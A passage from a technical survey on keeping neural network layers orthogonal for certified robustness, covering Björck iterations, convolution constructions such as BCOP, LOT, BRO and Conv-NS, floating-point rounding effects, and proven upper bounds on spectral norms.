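| 0.25 to 1 | 4 | 0.707 | 1 − 8·10⁻⁴ to 1 |
| 1 or more | full exponential | no limit | 1 |

Only the shortest series can push the norm above 1, and the program uses it for the smallest updates. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson chose the thresholds by experiment to balance accuracy and stability.

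They argue that SOC needs a longer series because its matrices are not small in this way. That is correct for a single exponential. But SOC recomputes its exponential from J at each training step, so truncation errors do not carry over to the next. In LipNeXt, X is the product of all the updates so far and keeps their errors. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson acknowledge that the truncation violates exact orthogonality and that the errors can accumulate and destabilize training.

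Their main remedy is to reset X after each epoch (one pass through the training data). The program replaces X with its polar factor, computed from a singular value decomposition.

How far X can drift between resets depends on how the updates spread over the planes. Suppose an epoch has 1,000 updates with norms just below 0.05. If they all act on the same single plane, the norm of X grows to 1.0002. Each LipNeXt block multiplies by one such matrix, by its transpose and by a second matrix, so a network of 32 blocks has 96 factors and K could reach 1.019. If the updates instead spread evenly over all 1,024 planes of a 2048 × 2048 matrix, the norm of X grows by less than one part in a billion.

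The second remedy concerns Lookahead, which regularly moves the weights back to the midpoint between their current and earlier values. The average of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal, so *LipNeXt* instead returns to the earlier matrix and applies half the sum of the Δs since then. Averaging the matrices themselves would have weakened gradients but could not have invalidated a certificate, because the average of two matrices with norm 1 has a norm of at most 1.

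*LipNeXt*'s claim to preserve orthogonality depends on the resets, because the program truncates its updates. Training returns a matrix that comes either directly from a reset or from one truncated update after a reset, depending on how the program counts steps. Truncation therefore adds at most about 2·10⁻⁷ to the norm of each final matrix. Rounding adds further error, and LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a low-precision number format.

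Hu, Hu and Fredrikson also trained a network without resets. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 was 72.3%, compared with 73.2% for the full method. Without the modified Lookahead it was 72.4%. The comparison shows that resets help training, but it does not measure how far the norms drifted. Without resets, the drift could build up throughout training. After 40,000 updates, the single-plane worst case gives a norm of 1.008 per matrix and a K of 2.1, so a certificate for that network would need a measured bound on its norms.

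## Convolutions built from nearly orthogonal matrices

A convolution is a linear map, so the Björck iteration could orthogonalize its matrix, but that matrix is very large. For a 32 × 32 image with 64 channels, it is 65,536 × 65,536, while a 3 × 3 kernel (the layer's filter) has only 36,864 weights. A single order-1 step on the full matrix would take about 6·10¹⁴ multiplications. Designers therefore orthogonalize smaller matrices and build the convolution from them. The construction determines whether a small error in those matrices stays small in the layer.

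### How the iteration widens a kernel

The large matrix T repeats the same weights at every position, so a program can carry out the step on the kernel instead. Two successive convolutions with kernels of widths a and b are equivalent to a single convolution with a kernel of width a + b − 1. T and its transpose Tᵀ are both convolutions of width k, so the product TTᵀT in the order-1 step, ½(3T − TTᵀT), has width 3k − 2.

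For example, take a one-dimensional signal with one channel and the kernel (½, ½), which averages neighbouring values. One step turns it into

(−0.0625, 0.5625, 0.5625, −0.0625).

*Muon Is Theoretically Wrong for Convolutions, but Empirically Effective* (Boissin, Massena and colleagues, 2026) proves that this kernel version is exactly the Björck iteration on T if the image wraps around at its edges (circular padding) and the kernel visits every pixel. The result therefore approaches the polar factor of T. But a kernel of width 3 grows to 7, 19 and then 55, so after three steps it is wider than the image. The polar factor of a small kernel generally has a kernel as large as the image, with 4.2 million weights in this case.

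### One small matrix per frequency

The Fourier transform splits T into much smaller matrices. It writes the image as a sum of perpendicular waves. Shifting a wave by one pixel only multiplies it by a complex number z with |z| = 1, where z depends on the wave's frequency. A one-dimensional kernel consists of k matrices A₀, A₁, …, called taps, which act on the channels. On a wave, the whole convolution then acts as the single matrix

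A₀ + A₁z + A₂z² + …

An image needs two such numbers, one for each direction. With circular padding, the singular values of T are the singular values of all these frequency matrices combined, so the layer's norm is the largest norm among these matrices. The averaging kernel (½, ½) acts as ½ + ½z. It preserves a constant signal (z = 1) and erases a signal that alternates in sign (z = −1).

### Reshaped kernels

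Reshaped kernel orthogonalization (RKO) writes a k × k kernel as a matrix with one row per output channel and k² columns per input channel. This matrix maps the image patch under the kernel to one output pixel. The program orthogonalizes the matrix with the Björck iteration and divides it by k.

Dividing by k compensates for the overlap between patches. Every pixel lies in k² patches, so the squared lengths of all the patches add up to k² times the squared length of the image. If the flat matrix has norm m, the output is at most k·m times as long as the input before the division and at most m times as long after it. The convolution therefore does not amplify any excess of m over 1. If m is at most 1, as it is after any order-1 step from a norm of at most 2, the layer is 1-Lipschitz.

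However, the layer is generally not orthogonal. Achour, Malgouyres and Mamalet (2021), in *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain that cutting an image into patches and multiplying by the flat matrix are both orthogonal maps up to scaling, but the first lengthens the vector and the second shortens it. The composition of two such maps need not be orthogonal.

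Counting how often each weight appears in T gives the size of the loss. Each weight appears once per pixel, so if the layer has equally many input and output channels and the flat matrix is exactly orthogonal, the squared singular values of T average 1 before division by k and 1/k² after it. In a 3 × 3 layer, at most one singular value in nine can then equal 1, however many Björck steps are run, and if that many do, all the others must be 0.

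Li and colleagues observed that training pushed many singular values of an RKO layer towards 0. On STL-10, a set of colour photographs, they also ran a distance test like that of Anil and colleagues, in which a higher estimate is better. Using MaxMin activations, they estimated 7.39 with spectral normalization, 8.95 with RKO and 9.91 with BCOP, their own orthogonal convolution.

Dividing by the convolution's actual norm instead of k would help only if that norm is well below k. Before any division, Boissin and colleagues measured an average norm of 1.83 for random kernels but between 2.94 and 2.99 for gradients from a CIFAR-10 network. The limit for 3 × 3 kernels is 3. Trained weights could behave differently from gradients, but the results show that the factor of k is not always pessimistic.

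### Block convolutions

BCOP builds its kernel from factors of width 2 that are each orthogonal. Each factor uses a projector P, a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues are all 0 or 1. The factor's kernel [P, I − P] leaves one part of the channel content in place and shifts the rest by one pixel, so it preserves the input's norm. For a k × k kernel, BCOP combines k − 1 vertical factors, k − 1 horizontal factors and an orthogonal matrix H that acts only on the channels.

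The program computes each projector as P = RRᵀ, where R comes from order-1 Björck steps and has half as many columns as rows. If R is only nearly orthogonal, P is only nearly a projector. A singular value σ of R gives P an eigenvalue p = σ², and the other eigenvalues are 0. Along the eigenvector for p, the factor multiplies a wave by

p + (1 − p)z.

With z = cos θ + i sin θ, the squared modulus of this number is

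1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − cos θ).

If p lies between 0 and 1, the modulus is at most 1 at every frequency. If p is above 1, the product p(1 − p) is negative, so the modulus exceeds 1 at every frequency except θ = 0 and peaks at 2p − 1 when z = −1. Because P and I − P have the same orthogonal eigenvectors, these moduli are also the factor's singular values.

| Singular value of R | Eigenvalue p | Singular values of the factor over all frequencies |
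|---|---|---|
| 0.033 | 0.001 | 0.998 to 1 |
| 0.707 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.975 | 0.951 | 0.90 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.001 | 1.002 | 1 to 1.004 |
| 1.202 | 1.446 | 1 to 1.89 |

A small excess η in R becomes an excess of about 4η in the factor, because squaring σ doubles it and 2p − 1 doubles it again. The norms of the factors then multiply. If H and every R have norm 1 + η, the norm of the whole kernel is at most

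(1 + η)·(2(1 + η)² − 1)^(2(k−1)),

which is about 1 + 17η for k = 3 and 1 + 25η for k = 4. All the factors peak at the same frequency, a checkerboard pattern, so the kernel can reach this bound if their stretched directions also line up.

In exact arithmetic, each layer in the published version of BCOP is 1-Lipschitz however early the iteration stops. One order-1 step from a norm of at most 2 leaves every σ at 1 or below, so p is at most 1. Other polynomials are much riskier in BCOP than in a fully connected layer. With the quintic (2, −1.5, 0.5), the bound K over 30 layers is 1.054 for fully connected layers and about 2.4 for BCOP convolutions with 3 × 3 kernels. Muon's quintic could give a single BCOP layer a norm of 15.

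Singular values below 1 also affect BCOP differently. In a fully connected layer, a singular value that has only reached 0.033 removes almost all of the signal along its direction. In a BCOP factor it removes at most 0.2%, because the factor preserves the signal when the eigenvalue p is 0 as well as when it is 1. The loss is greatest at p = ½, where the factor averages neighbouring pixels along that direction and erases the checkerboard pattern. Small singular values of H, however, shrink the signal directly.

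The rank of P is the number of its eigenvalues equal to 1. No continuous path of exact projectors connects projectors of different ranks, so gradient training cannot change the rank. Li and colleagues fix the rank at half the number of channels. They prove that a layer with twice as many channels and half-rank projectors can reproduce any kernel built from projectors of other ranks, but it needs four times as many parameters.

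### Iterating at every frequency

*LOT* (Xu, Li and Li, 2022) runs an iteration on every frequency matrix instead of on a few small building blocks. It pads each side of the image with k rows or columns of zeros, where k is the kernel width, so a 32 × 32 image with a 3 × 3 kernel has 38 × 38 = 1,444 frequencies. At each frequency, it runs ten steps of the coupled Newton iteration, which in exact arithmetic gives the same matrices as the order-1 Björck iteration. After training, it computes the frequency matrices once and stores them.

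The iterations at different frequencies don't interact, so their errors don't multiply within a layer. The layer's norm is the largest norm among its frequencies, so a single frequency with norm 1.01 is enough to put the layer's norm 1% above 1. Averaging over frequencies can hide this excess.

Before iterating, LOT divides each frequency matrix V by the square root of ‖VV*‖_F, where V* is the conjugate transpose of V. This divisor is at least the norm of V, so every scaled matrix starts with norm at most 1, without any power iteration. When V has c equal singular values, the divisor is c^(1/4) times the norm, or 2.8 times for 64 channels, and the iteration needs two or three extra steps to compensate. The published pseudocode has a plain transpose in this formula, although the next line uses V*. The formula would not bound the norm with a plain transpose, since for the row (1, i) it gives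 1 + i² = 0, while the true norm is √2.

Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the norm after finitely many steps, but the bound can be well above 1. For a matrix with singular values between 0.05 and 1, the bound after ten steps is 1.79, while the actual norm is 1 and the smallest singular value has risen to 0.9995. The bound is loose because it is derived from the distance to the polar factor, which also includes how far singular values fall below 1. A lemma in the same proof gives the stronger result that a certificate needs. It bounds the singular values directly and shows that none exceeds 1 after the first step.

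Xu and colleagues found that the largest singular value was below 1 in every layer of their trained networks, and they judged ten steps enough for convergence. The largest singular value supports the Lipschitz bound but cannot show whether the iteration has converged, because it stays at or below 1 even if the small singular values are still far from 1.

LOT also weakens orthogonality on purpose. Many of its layers output the average of their input and the result of the orthogonal convolution. Averaging keeps the layer 1-Lipschitz and halves any excess of the convolution's Lipschitz constant over 1, but it can shorten vectors. In a 20-layer network, averaging raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 from 62.1% to 63.5%. Xu and colleagues say that averaging makes training smoother, which apparently outweighed the shortening of vectors.

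### Zero padding

Many networks surround an image with zeros instead of wrapping it around. At the border, part of the kernel then falls on zeros, and some of the signal moves out of the image. Li and colleagues prove that a one-dimensional convolution with zero padding can be orthogonal only if its kernel has width 1. In the middle of the signal, a row of T contains every tap, and orthogonality requires

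Σ AᵢAᵢᵀ = I.

The first row contains only the centre tap and the taps on one side, and the last row contains only the centre tap and the taps on the other side. Both shorter sums must also equal I. Adding them and subtracting the full sum leaves A₀A₀ᵀ = I for the centre tap, so the other taps must be zero. Li and colleagues therefore use circular padding.

The Lipschitz bound still holds with zero padding. The layer gives the same output as placing the image on a larger canvas of zeros, applying the circular convolution there, and cropping the result. Placing the image on the canvas preserves length, and cropping cannot increase it. The layer's norm is therefore at most the norm of the circular convolution on the larger canvas, which is at most the maximum over all frequencies.

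This maximum has to cover the frequencies of the larger canvas, which differ from those of the original image. The kernel (½, −½) has norm 1 at z = −1, but a circular signal of length 5 does not contain that frequency, and the largest norm among its five frequencies is 0.951. With zero padding, the norm on a signal of length 5 is 0.960, so a certifier that checked only those five frequencies would underestimate it by about 1%.

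The bounds for RKO and BCOP hold at every frequency, so they hold for every image size and for both circular and zero padding. LOT iterates on the larger canvas and crops afterwards, so its bound also covers its zero padding. Xu and colleagues report that zero padding gave better robustness than circular padding, even though the layer was no longer exactly orthogonal.

### Cropping the kernel after every step

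Convolutional Newton–Schulz (Conv-NS), which Boissin and colleagues developed for the Muon optimizer, runs the iteration on the kernel itself. After each order-1 step, it crops the kernel to the original k × k window to keep it from widening. Without cropping, the iteration would keep a norm of at most 1, but Boissin and colleagues note that cropping can push the norm above 1.

For example, the averaging kernel (½, ½) has norm 1. The first step widens it to (−0.0625, 0.5625, 0.5625, −0.0625), which still has norm 1 and taps that add up to 1. Cropping removes the two negative taps and leaves (0.5625, 0.5625), which has norm 1.125. Further steps converge to (0.577, 0.577), which has norm 1.155.

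Orthogonal kernels of width 2 exist in this example, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the iteration cannot reach one from equal taps because it keeps them equal. If the taps start out unequal, the iteration can reach an orthogonal kernel, though the norm may approach 1 from above. Starting from (0.9, 0.1), the norm goes from 1 to 1.045, 1.032 and 1.018, and near the end each step only halves the excess over 1. Stopping a cropped iteration early can therefore invalidate a certificate.

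Each cropped step is also a gradient descent step on the kernel's squared residual. The paper's main text describes the method as converging to a minimum of this residual, but the theorem in its appendix proves only convergence to a critical point, where the gradient is zero, and assumes that the kernels stay bounded and the steps are small enough. The kernel (0.577, 0.577), for example, is a critical point but not a minimum.

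When no orthogonal kernel exists, the best possible limit is a kernel with the smallest achievable residual. An orthogonal kernel always exists for a layer that visits every pixel, because a single orthogonal tap is one, but may not exist for a layer that skips pixels. For example, a 1 × 1 kernel that reads every second pixel in each direction and doubles the number of channels ignores three quarters of the pixels. It also produces twice as many numbers as it reads, so its rows cannot all be perpendicular. The patches don't overlap, so the layer has the same norm as the flat matrix. The residual is smallest when all the singular values of the flat matrix equal 1, so the best limit here has a norm of 1 and is safe for a certificate.

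To counteract the growth from cropping, Boissin and colleagues multiply the kernel by 0.91 at each step. They undo the last multiplication at the end, which can raise a norm of 1 to 1.10. After ten steps, the norms they measured averaged 1.14 for random kernels and 1.26 to 1.28 for training gradients. Thirty layers, each with a norm of 1.14, would give K = 51.

Such norms do no harm in Muon. In one-epoch CIFAR-10 runs, accuracy on held-out images was highest at ten steps (87.6%) and fell to 85.1% at 100 steps. A certified layer, however, could use Conv-NS only if the program computed an upper bound on the norm of the final kernel and accounted for any excess.

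### From a kernel residual to the norm

For a convolution T with kernel width k, TTᵀ and the residual TTᵀ − I are both convolutions of width 2k − 1. Achour and colleagues study the sum L of the squared entries of the residual's kernel as a training penalty, for layers whose output has no more entries than their input. L is zero exactly when the layer is orthogonal, and it can be computed from the layer's kernel without knowing the image size.

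The squared Frobenius norm of TTᵀ − I equals L times the number of output positions, so a bound on the layer's norm based on it would be looser for larger images. For L = 10⁻⁶, the bound would be 1.016 for a 32 × 32 output and 1.106 for a 224 × 224 output.

Achour and colleagues prove that a small L keeps the layer nearly orthogonal even for large images. The frequency matrices give a simple version of such a bound. At each frequency, the residual is a sum of (2k − 1)² taps, each multiplied by a number of modulus 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its spectral norm is at most (2k − 1)√L, so

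‖T‖₂² ≤ 1 + (2k − 1)√L.

This bound does not depend on image size. For a 3 × 3 kernel and L = 10⁻⁶, the norm is at most 1.0025. Keeping the norm below 1.0001 requires L to be about 1.6·10⁻⁹ or less.

Like any measure of the whole residual, L also counts singular values below 1, so a kernel with a smaller L can have a larger norm. Measurements by Boissin and colleagues on random kernels include such cases:

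| Kernel | Norm of the convolution | L |
|---|---|---|
| RKO, without division by k | 1.83 | 14.40 |
| RKO, divided by its own norm | 1.00 | 9.13 |
| Ten Conv-NS steps | 1.14 | 3.38 |
| Nearly orthogonal kernel from a slower search | 1.07 | 0.10 |

Only the second kernel meets the Lipschitz bound of 1, although its L is about 90 times that of the last kernel. For a 3 × 3 kernel with L = 0.10, the bound above allows a norm of up to 1.61, while the measured norm is 1.07. L is therefore useful for a certificate only when it is very small. At larger values, the certifier needs a direct bound on the norm of the convolution.

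## Rounding error in the computed weights

In exact arithmetic, one order-1 Björck step applied to a matrix with norm at most 2 leaves every singular value at 1 or below, and further steps bring them as close to 1 as the designer wants. Computers round the result of almost every operation, so some singular values end up slightly above 1 no matter how many steps the program runs. The excess is usually below one millionth in float32, the standard format for weights, but it can reach a few thousandths in the shorter formats that speed up training.

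### Number formats

A floating-point number has a sign, a power of two and a fixed number t of significant binary digits. *Fast and Stable Triangular Inversion for Delta-Rule Linear Transformers* (Sobczyk, Gottardo and colleagues, 2026) states the standard model of rounding, in which storing a number x gives x(1 + θ) with |θ| ≤ u, and each addition or multiplication has a relative error of at most u. The unit roundoff u is 2⁻ᵗ.

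| Format | Significant bits | u |
|---|---|---|
| float64 | 53 | 1.1·10⁻¹⁶ |
| float32 | 24 | 6.0·10⁻⁸ |
| TF32 | 11 | 4.9·10⁻⁴ |
| float16 | 11 | 4.9·10⁻⁴ |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 3.9·10⁻³ |

TF32 is a calculation mode of Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). The program stores its numbers in float32, but the GPU rounds the inputs of each matrix product to 11 significant bits and then adds up the products in float32.

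### A floor that more steps cannot lower

The rotation matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) is exactly orthogonal. In bfloat16, 0.6 becomes 154/256 and 0.8 becomes 205/256. Both are slightly too large, so both singular values of the stored matrix are 1.0016. In float16, 0.6 rounds up and 0.8 rounds down, which gives singular values of 0.9999. In float32, both singular values are 1.00000002.

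An order-1 step multiplies the bfloat16 matrix by 0.9984 and gives entries of 0.6006 and 0.7995, which match those of an orthogonal matrix to four digits. But these entries round back to 154/256 and 205/256 in bfloat16, so the matrix does not change, and its norm is still 1.0016 after a thousand steps. If the program also keeps AᵀA in bfloat16, the diagonal entries of 1.0031 round to 1 and the computed residual is exactly zero, so the program cannot detect the excess.

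The same happens in larger matrices. In exact arithmetic, a step replaces a small residual E with about −¾E², so a single step can repair a nearly orthogonal matrix, as *Iterative Refinement of Schur decompositions* (2022) shows. In floating point, the step also adds some error Δ to the matrix, and the new residual is approximately

−¾E² + UᵀΔ + ΔᵀU,

where U is the polar factor. The first term can only lower the singular values, but in float32 E is eventually about 10⁻⁷, so E² is about 10⁻¹⁴ and far too small to offset the other two terms. If rounding raises and lowers entries equally often, the eigenvalues of UᵀΔ + ΔᵀU add up to roughly zero, so some are positive. A converged iteration therefore leaves singular values on both sides of 1, and another step only replaces the old rounding errors with new ones.

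### What numerical analysis proves

Nakatsukasa and Higham (2012) prove in *Backward Stability of Iterations for Computing the Polar Decomposition* that the order-1 iteration is backward stable if the starting norm is safely below √3. The polar decomposition writes A as UH, where U is orthogonal and H is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. Backward stability means that the computed factors multiply to a matrix very close to A, that the computed U is very close to an orthogonal matrix, and that the computed H is close to a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. The definition allows small errors in U because, as they note, one cannot expect a computed U to be exactly orthogonal.

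The iteration can be unstable when a singular value is near √3. Nakatsukasa and Higham tested it in float64 on 3 × 3 matrices with singular values 1, √3 − δ and √3 − δ. Each error in the table is the relative difference between the test matrix A and the product of its computed factors.

| δ | Error without scaling | Steps | Error after dividing by the norm | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5·10⁻¹⁶ | 6 | 2.8·10⁻¹⁶ | 6 |
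| 10⁻⁵ | 8.7·10⁻¹³ | 32 | 3.7·10⁻¹⁶ | 7 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.1·10⁻⁷ | 61 | 1.7·10⁻¹⁶ | 7 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.5·10⁻³ | 90 | 2.6·10⁻¹⁶ | 7 |

The first step sends a singular value of √3 − δ to about 3δ. If δ is tiny, rounding errors are no longer small compared with this value, and they change the directions whose singular values later steps bring back to 1. The resulting error is about u/(3δ), so the program finds the wrong orthogonal matrix, which could disturb training. This should not endanger the certificate, because the later steps still bring the singular values close to 1, whatever their directions.

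Faster variants of the iteration can be unstable. Nakatsukasa and Higham show that the best rescaling between steps pushes the norm of an ill-conditioned matrix back towards √3 and makes the iteration unstable. Chen and Chow (2014) use Nakatsukasa and Higham's theory to justify a stable scaling that roughly halves the number of steps. In *The Polar Express*, Amsel, Persson and colleagues (2025) tune a different polynomial for each step of Muon's iteration, which runs in bfloat16. They divide the input of each polynomial by 1.01 because rounding can lift a singular value slightly above the range that the polynomial was designed for, and the value may then grow without limit. The order-1 iteration does not need this protection, because it pulls back any value below √3.

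Nakatsukasa and Higham ran QDWH, a polar iteration based on QR factorizations, on 105 kinds of float64 matrix with up to 250 columns. The largest residual ‖E‖_F/√n was 3.9·10⁻¹⁵, and one order-1 step at the end reduced it to at most 5.5·10⁻¹⁶, or about 5u. Their stability proof for QDWH assumes that rows and columns are reordered, but the method also did well without reordering. *PolarGrad* (2025) notes that the evidence of stability for ZOLO-PD, a related method, is only experimental.

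If float32 reached the same multiple of u, a 1024 × 1024 matrix would have ‖E‖_F of about 9·10⁻⁶ and a norm of at most 1.000005. Thirty such layers would give a K of at most 1.00014. A certificate cannot rely on this extrapolation. The stability theorem gives no usable number either, because Nakatsukasa and Higham omit the constants that depend on the matrix's size.

### Why the coupled form behaves differently

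The coupled iteration in LOT computes the inverse square root of AᵀA and then multiplies A by it. In exact arithmetic this gives the same matrices as the order-1 iteration, but rounding errors affect the two differently.

Suppose that A has a largest singular value of 1 and another of 0.001, so that AᵀA has eigenvalues of 1 and 10⁻⁶. Rounding AᵀA in float32 can shift the small eigenvalue by about 6·10⁻⁸, which is 6% of its value. If the shift is downwards, the converged iteration gives that direction a singular value of

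0.001/√(0.94·10⁻⁶) ≈ 1.031.

The direct iteration would correct this error at the next step, because it recomputes XᵀX from the current matrix X. The coupled iteration uses A only at the start and at the end. In between, its corrections depend only on how far its two matrices are from being inverses of each other, and the two matrices can be inverses even if both correspond to a slightly wrong AᵀA.

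For a singular value s, the excess after convergence is about u/(2s²). In float64, this is about 6·10⁻¹¹ for s = 0.001, which is a good reason to use 64-bit precision. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* says LOT's authors recommend it. LOT's ten steps also limit the excess. They enlarge a small singular value at most 58 times, so a value of 0.001 ends at no more than 0.058, well below 1. Running more steps in float32 to make the layer more orthogonal could therefore make the certificate less safe.

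One direct order-1 step at the end would turn the 1.031 into 0.9985, leaving only the rounding error of that step.

### Storing the finished matrix

A program can compute the weights in one format and store them in another. This cast is a separate source of error that affects even a perfectly orthogonal matrix.

The cast changes each entry by at most u times its own size, so the Frobenius norm of the change is at most u times that of the matrix. A matrix with n orthonormal columns has a Frobenius norm of √n, so the cast changes its spectral norm by at most u√n. Sobczyk and colleagues give the same bound for general rounding of a matrix.

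Reaching this limit would require almost every entry to have the largest possible error and all the errors to stretch the same direction. If the errors are independent and the entries look like those of a random orthogonal matrix, random-matrix theory predicts an excess of only about 0.6u for a square matrix of any size. The table gives the limit and this typical excess for n = 1024. The last two columns assume 30 layers with the typical excess and a claimed radius of 36/255.

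| Storage format | Largest possible norm | Typical norm | K for 30 layers | Guaranteed radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 1 + 1.9·10⁻⁶ | 1 + 3.6·10⁻⁸ | 1.000001 | 35.99996/255 |
| float16 | 1.016 | 1.0003 | 1.009 | 35.7/255 |
| bfloat16 | 1.125 | 1.00235 | 1.073 | 33.6/255 |

Casting to float32 has little effect even in the worst case, but casting to bfloat16 typically reduces the radius by almost 7%. With bfloat16, thirty layers at the upper limit would give a K of 34. Computing the weights in float64 does not help if the program then stores them in bfloat16.

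This matters for *LipNeXt*, which trains in low precision. Its resets after each epoch cannot remove rounding error from a later cast. If a network with 32 blocks stored its 96 matrix factors in bfloat16, the typical excess would give a K of about 1.25. Keeping the certified matrices in float32 would avoid this error, although the network could still round them when it runs.

### Reduced precision by default

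A program that declares its weights as float32 may still orthogonalize them in TF32. PyTorch allowed TF32 by default for matrix products in versions 1.7 to 1.11. Version 1.12 returned these products to full float32 but still allowed TF32 for convolutions. TensorFlow allows TF32 by default for both. TF32 takes effect only on GPUs that support it, and the defaults can change between versions, so a certifier should set the mode explicitly.

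Suppose the program computes each step as ½(3A − AAᵀA) for a 1024 × 1024 matrix A. Even if A is already orthogonal, the GPU multiplies a rounded copy of it. If the rounding errors are independent, the new matrix has a norm of about 1.0004. The excess over 1 is about a thousand times what one would expect from float32, and it gives a K of 1.013 over 30 layers. More steps do not help, because the GPU rounds the inputs again each time.

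The order of operations also affects the error. If the program instead multiplies A by the whole bracket I + ½(I − AᵀA), which is equivalent in exact arithmetic, the step orthogonalizes the rounded copy itself, and the remaining excess is only about 2·10⁻⁵.

A residual check in TF32 is also unreliable, because it measures the rounded copy. For an exactly orthogonal 1024 × 1024 matrix, it would typically show errors of up to 5·10⁻⁵ in single entries and about 6·10⁻⁴ in spectral norm. The entries would pass a test with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, so a programmer might assume float32 accuracy. The check needs at least full float32 products, and preferably float64.

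Mixed-precision training carries a similar risk. PyTorch's automatic mode converts the inputs of matrix products to float16 or bfloat16 while the network runs. If the Björck iteration runs inside the layer, as in Anil and colleagues' method, PyTorch also converts the inputs of its matrix products unless the programmer excludes them.

### Layers that need no iteration

Block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layers avoid the stopping error by using a closed formula. From an unconstrained matrix V with more rows than columns, the program computes

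W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

This matrix reverses every direction in the space spanned by V's columns and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged, so it is exactly orthogonal. For convolutions, the program applies the formula at every frequency. The BRO paper concludes that avoiding iteration ensures orthogonality and a valid certificate.

That conclusion holds in exact arithmetic, but the computed inverse of VᵀV also has rounding errors. If the inverse is too large by a relative amount φ along one of V's directions, W multiplies vectors in that direction by −(1 + 2φ) instead of −1. If the inverse is slightly too small, W shrinks them. Rounding can cause either error, so a BRO layer's Lipschitz constant can exceed 1, as a converged Björck layer's can.

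The size of the error depends on V's condition number κ, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. The matrix being inverted has condition number κ², and even a good inversion algorithm has a relative error roughly proportional to u times that number, so the excess is on the order of 2κ²u. A random V with a quarter as many columns as rows, a ratio the paper uses for some networks, has a κ of about 3 and would give an excess of about 10⁻⁶ in float32. If training raised κ to 100, the excess could reach 10⁻³. A Cayley layer also inverts a matrix, I − A/2, whose singular values are all at least 1, so this matrix remains well-conditioned unless A is large.

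Avoiding iteration does not by itself make a calculation more accurate. Sobczyk and colleagues compare methods for inverting triangular matrices and find that an iterative Newton–Schulz method is stable, while a direct method based on the characteristic polynomial is not. In one experiment, an unstable inversion reduced the accuracy of the language model Qwen3.6 on a standard knowledge test from 76.1% to 0.2%.

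The BRO paper also compares its layer with LOT. When LOT started from random weights instead of its usual identity matrix, its frequency matrices were still not orthogonal after 50 steps, five times the recommended number. The paper measures this with the condition number, which is 1 for an orthogonal matrix. In exact arithmetic, 50 steps bring every singular value that starts above about 10⁻⁸ close to 1, so the remaining gap comes either from even smaller values or from numerical errors. The result is good evidence against LOT's training stability, but it does not show that the certificate fails. A matrix with singular values of 1 and 0.1 has a condition number of 10 and is still 1-Lipschitz. A low condition number does not guarantee the bound either, since a matrix whose singular values all equal 1.01 has a condition number of 1 and exceeds it.

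BRONet, the network built from these layers, also relies on some estimated norms. Its first layer is an ordinary convolution whose norm the training only regularizes, and the ImageNet version has six more such layers. The paper describes power iteration as the usual way to estimate their norms, so these norms need a proven upper bound however accurate the BRO layers are.

The BRONet paper supports its certificates with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, BRONet-M classified 76.1% of the images correctly under attack, and its certified accuracy was 69.9%. If every certificate is valid, accuracy under attack must be at least as high as certified accuracy, but this comparison would miss an excess of 10⁻⁶ in the Lipschitz constant, and probably one of 1%.

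Other published checks are also too coarse to detect float32 rounding. Orthogonium's tests allow deviations of 10⁻⁴ or more, and Xu and colleagues report, without a rigorous error bound, that the largest singular values in LOT's trained layers were below 1. This literature appears to contain no measurements of trained orthogonal layers precise enough to distinguish a norm of 1.000001 from 1. Such a measurement would have to use the stored weights and a more precise format than the one used to compute them.

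## Upper bounds and rescaling that restore the guarantee

A converged orthogonal layer in float32 probably has a spectral norm within a few millionths of 1, but a certificate requires proof. A certifier can provide it by computing an upper bound B on the spectral norm of each stored matrix. The bound depends only on the stored numbers, so it holds however the program produced them, even if it stopped an iteration early, truncated a series or rounded badly.

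The program has to compute B after the last change to the weights. If it bounds a float32 matrix and then converts it to bfloat16, the bound no longer applies to the matrix that the network uses.

### Dividing the weights or correcting the certificate

Suppose the layers have Lipschitz bounds B₁, B₂ and so on, with product K. The certifier can leave the weights unchanged and report a radius of margin/(√2·K), or it can divide each weight matrix by its bound and certify with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

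With ReLU or MaxMin, both options give the same radii in exact arithmetic, because scaling the input of these activations by a positive number scales their output by the same number. The program must also divide each layer's bias by the product of all the bounds up to that layer. This divides all scores and margins by K and leaves the predictions unchanged. If the program divides only the weights, the biases become too large relative to the signal, so the network computes a different function and the certifier has to measure its margins again.

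Dividing by B also rounds every entry again, which can raise the norm slightly above 1, as a cast can. The program therefore has to divide by slightly more than B or compute a new bound for the quotient. Correcting the certificate avoids this problem, so it is simpler for a finished network.

Prach and Lampert warn that dividing only after training gives poor results, because the output range shrinks by the product of all the divisors. This matters a great deal for a network trained without constraints, where K can be very large. In a nearly orthogonal network K is close to 1, so very little range is lost.

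### Why power iteration cannot serve as proof

Power iteration approaches the norm from below, so an estimate of 1.000 proves only that the norm is at least 1.000. A certificate requires a proven upper bound on the norm.

Waiting until the estimate settles does not help. For example, the 512 × 512 identity matrix plus 0.000448 in every entry has a norm of 1.23, but a typical random starting vector has only 1/512 of its squared length along the stretched direction. The estimates begin with 1.0005, 1.0011, 1.0026 and 1.0058, so a program that stops when the estimate changes by less than 0.001 would stop after one round and report a norm of 1.001.

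Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) compared power iteration with Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above, in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*. They tested both methods on 100 random 2000 × 1000 matrices, with a full singular value decomposition as the reference.

| Method | Steps | Average relative error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
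| Power iteration | 10 | −3.3·10⁻² | 1.1 ms |
| Power iteration | 100 | −1.4·10⁻³ | 10 ms |
| Power iteration | 1,000 | −2.4·10⁻⁶ | 104 ms |
| Gram iteration | 10 | +6.8·10⁻⁶ | 1.8 ms |
| Gram iteration | 12 | +4.3·10⁻¹² | 2.1 ms |
| Singular value decomposition | – | 0 | 1,470 ms |

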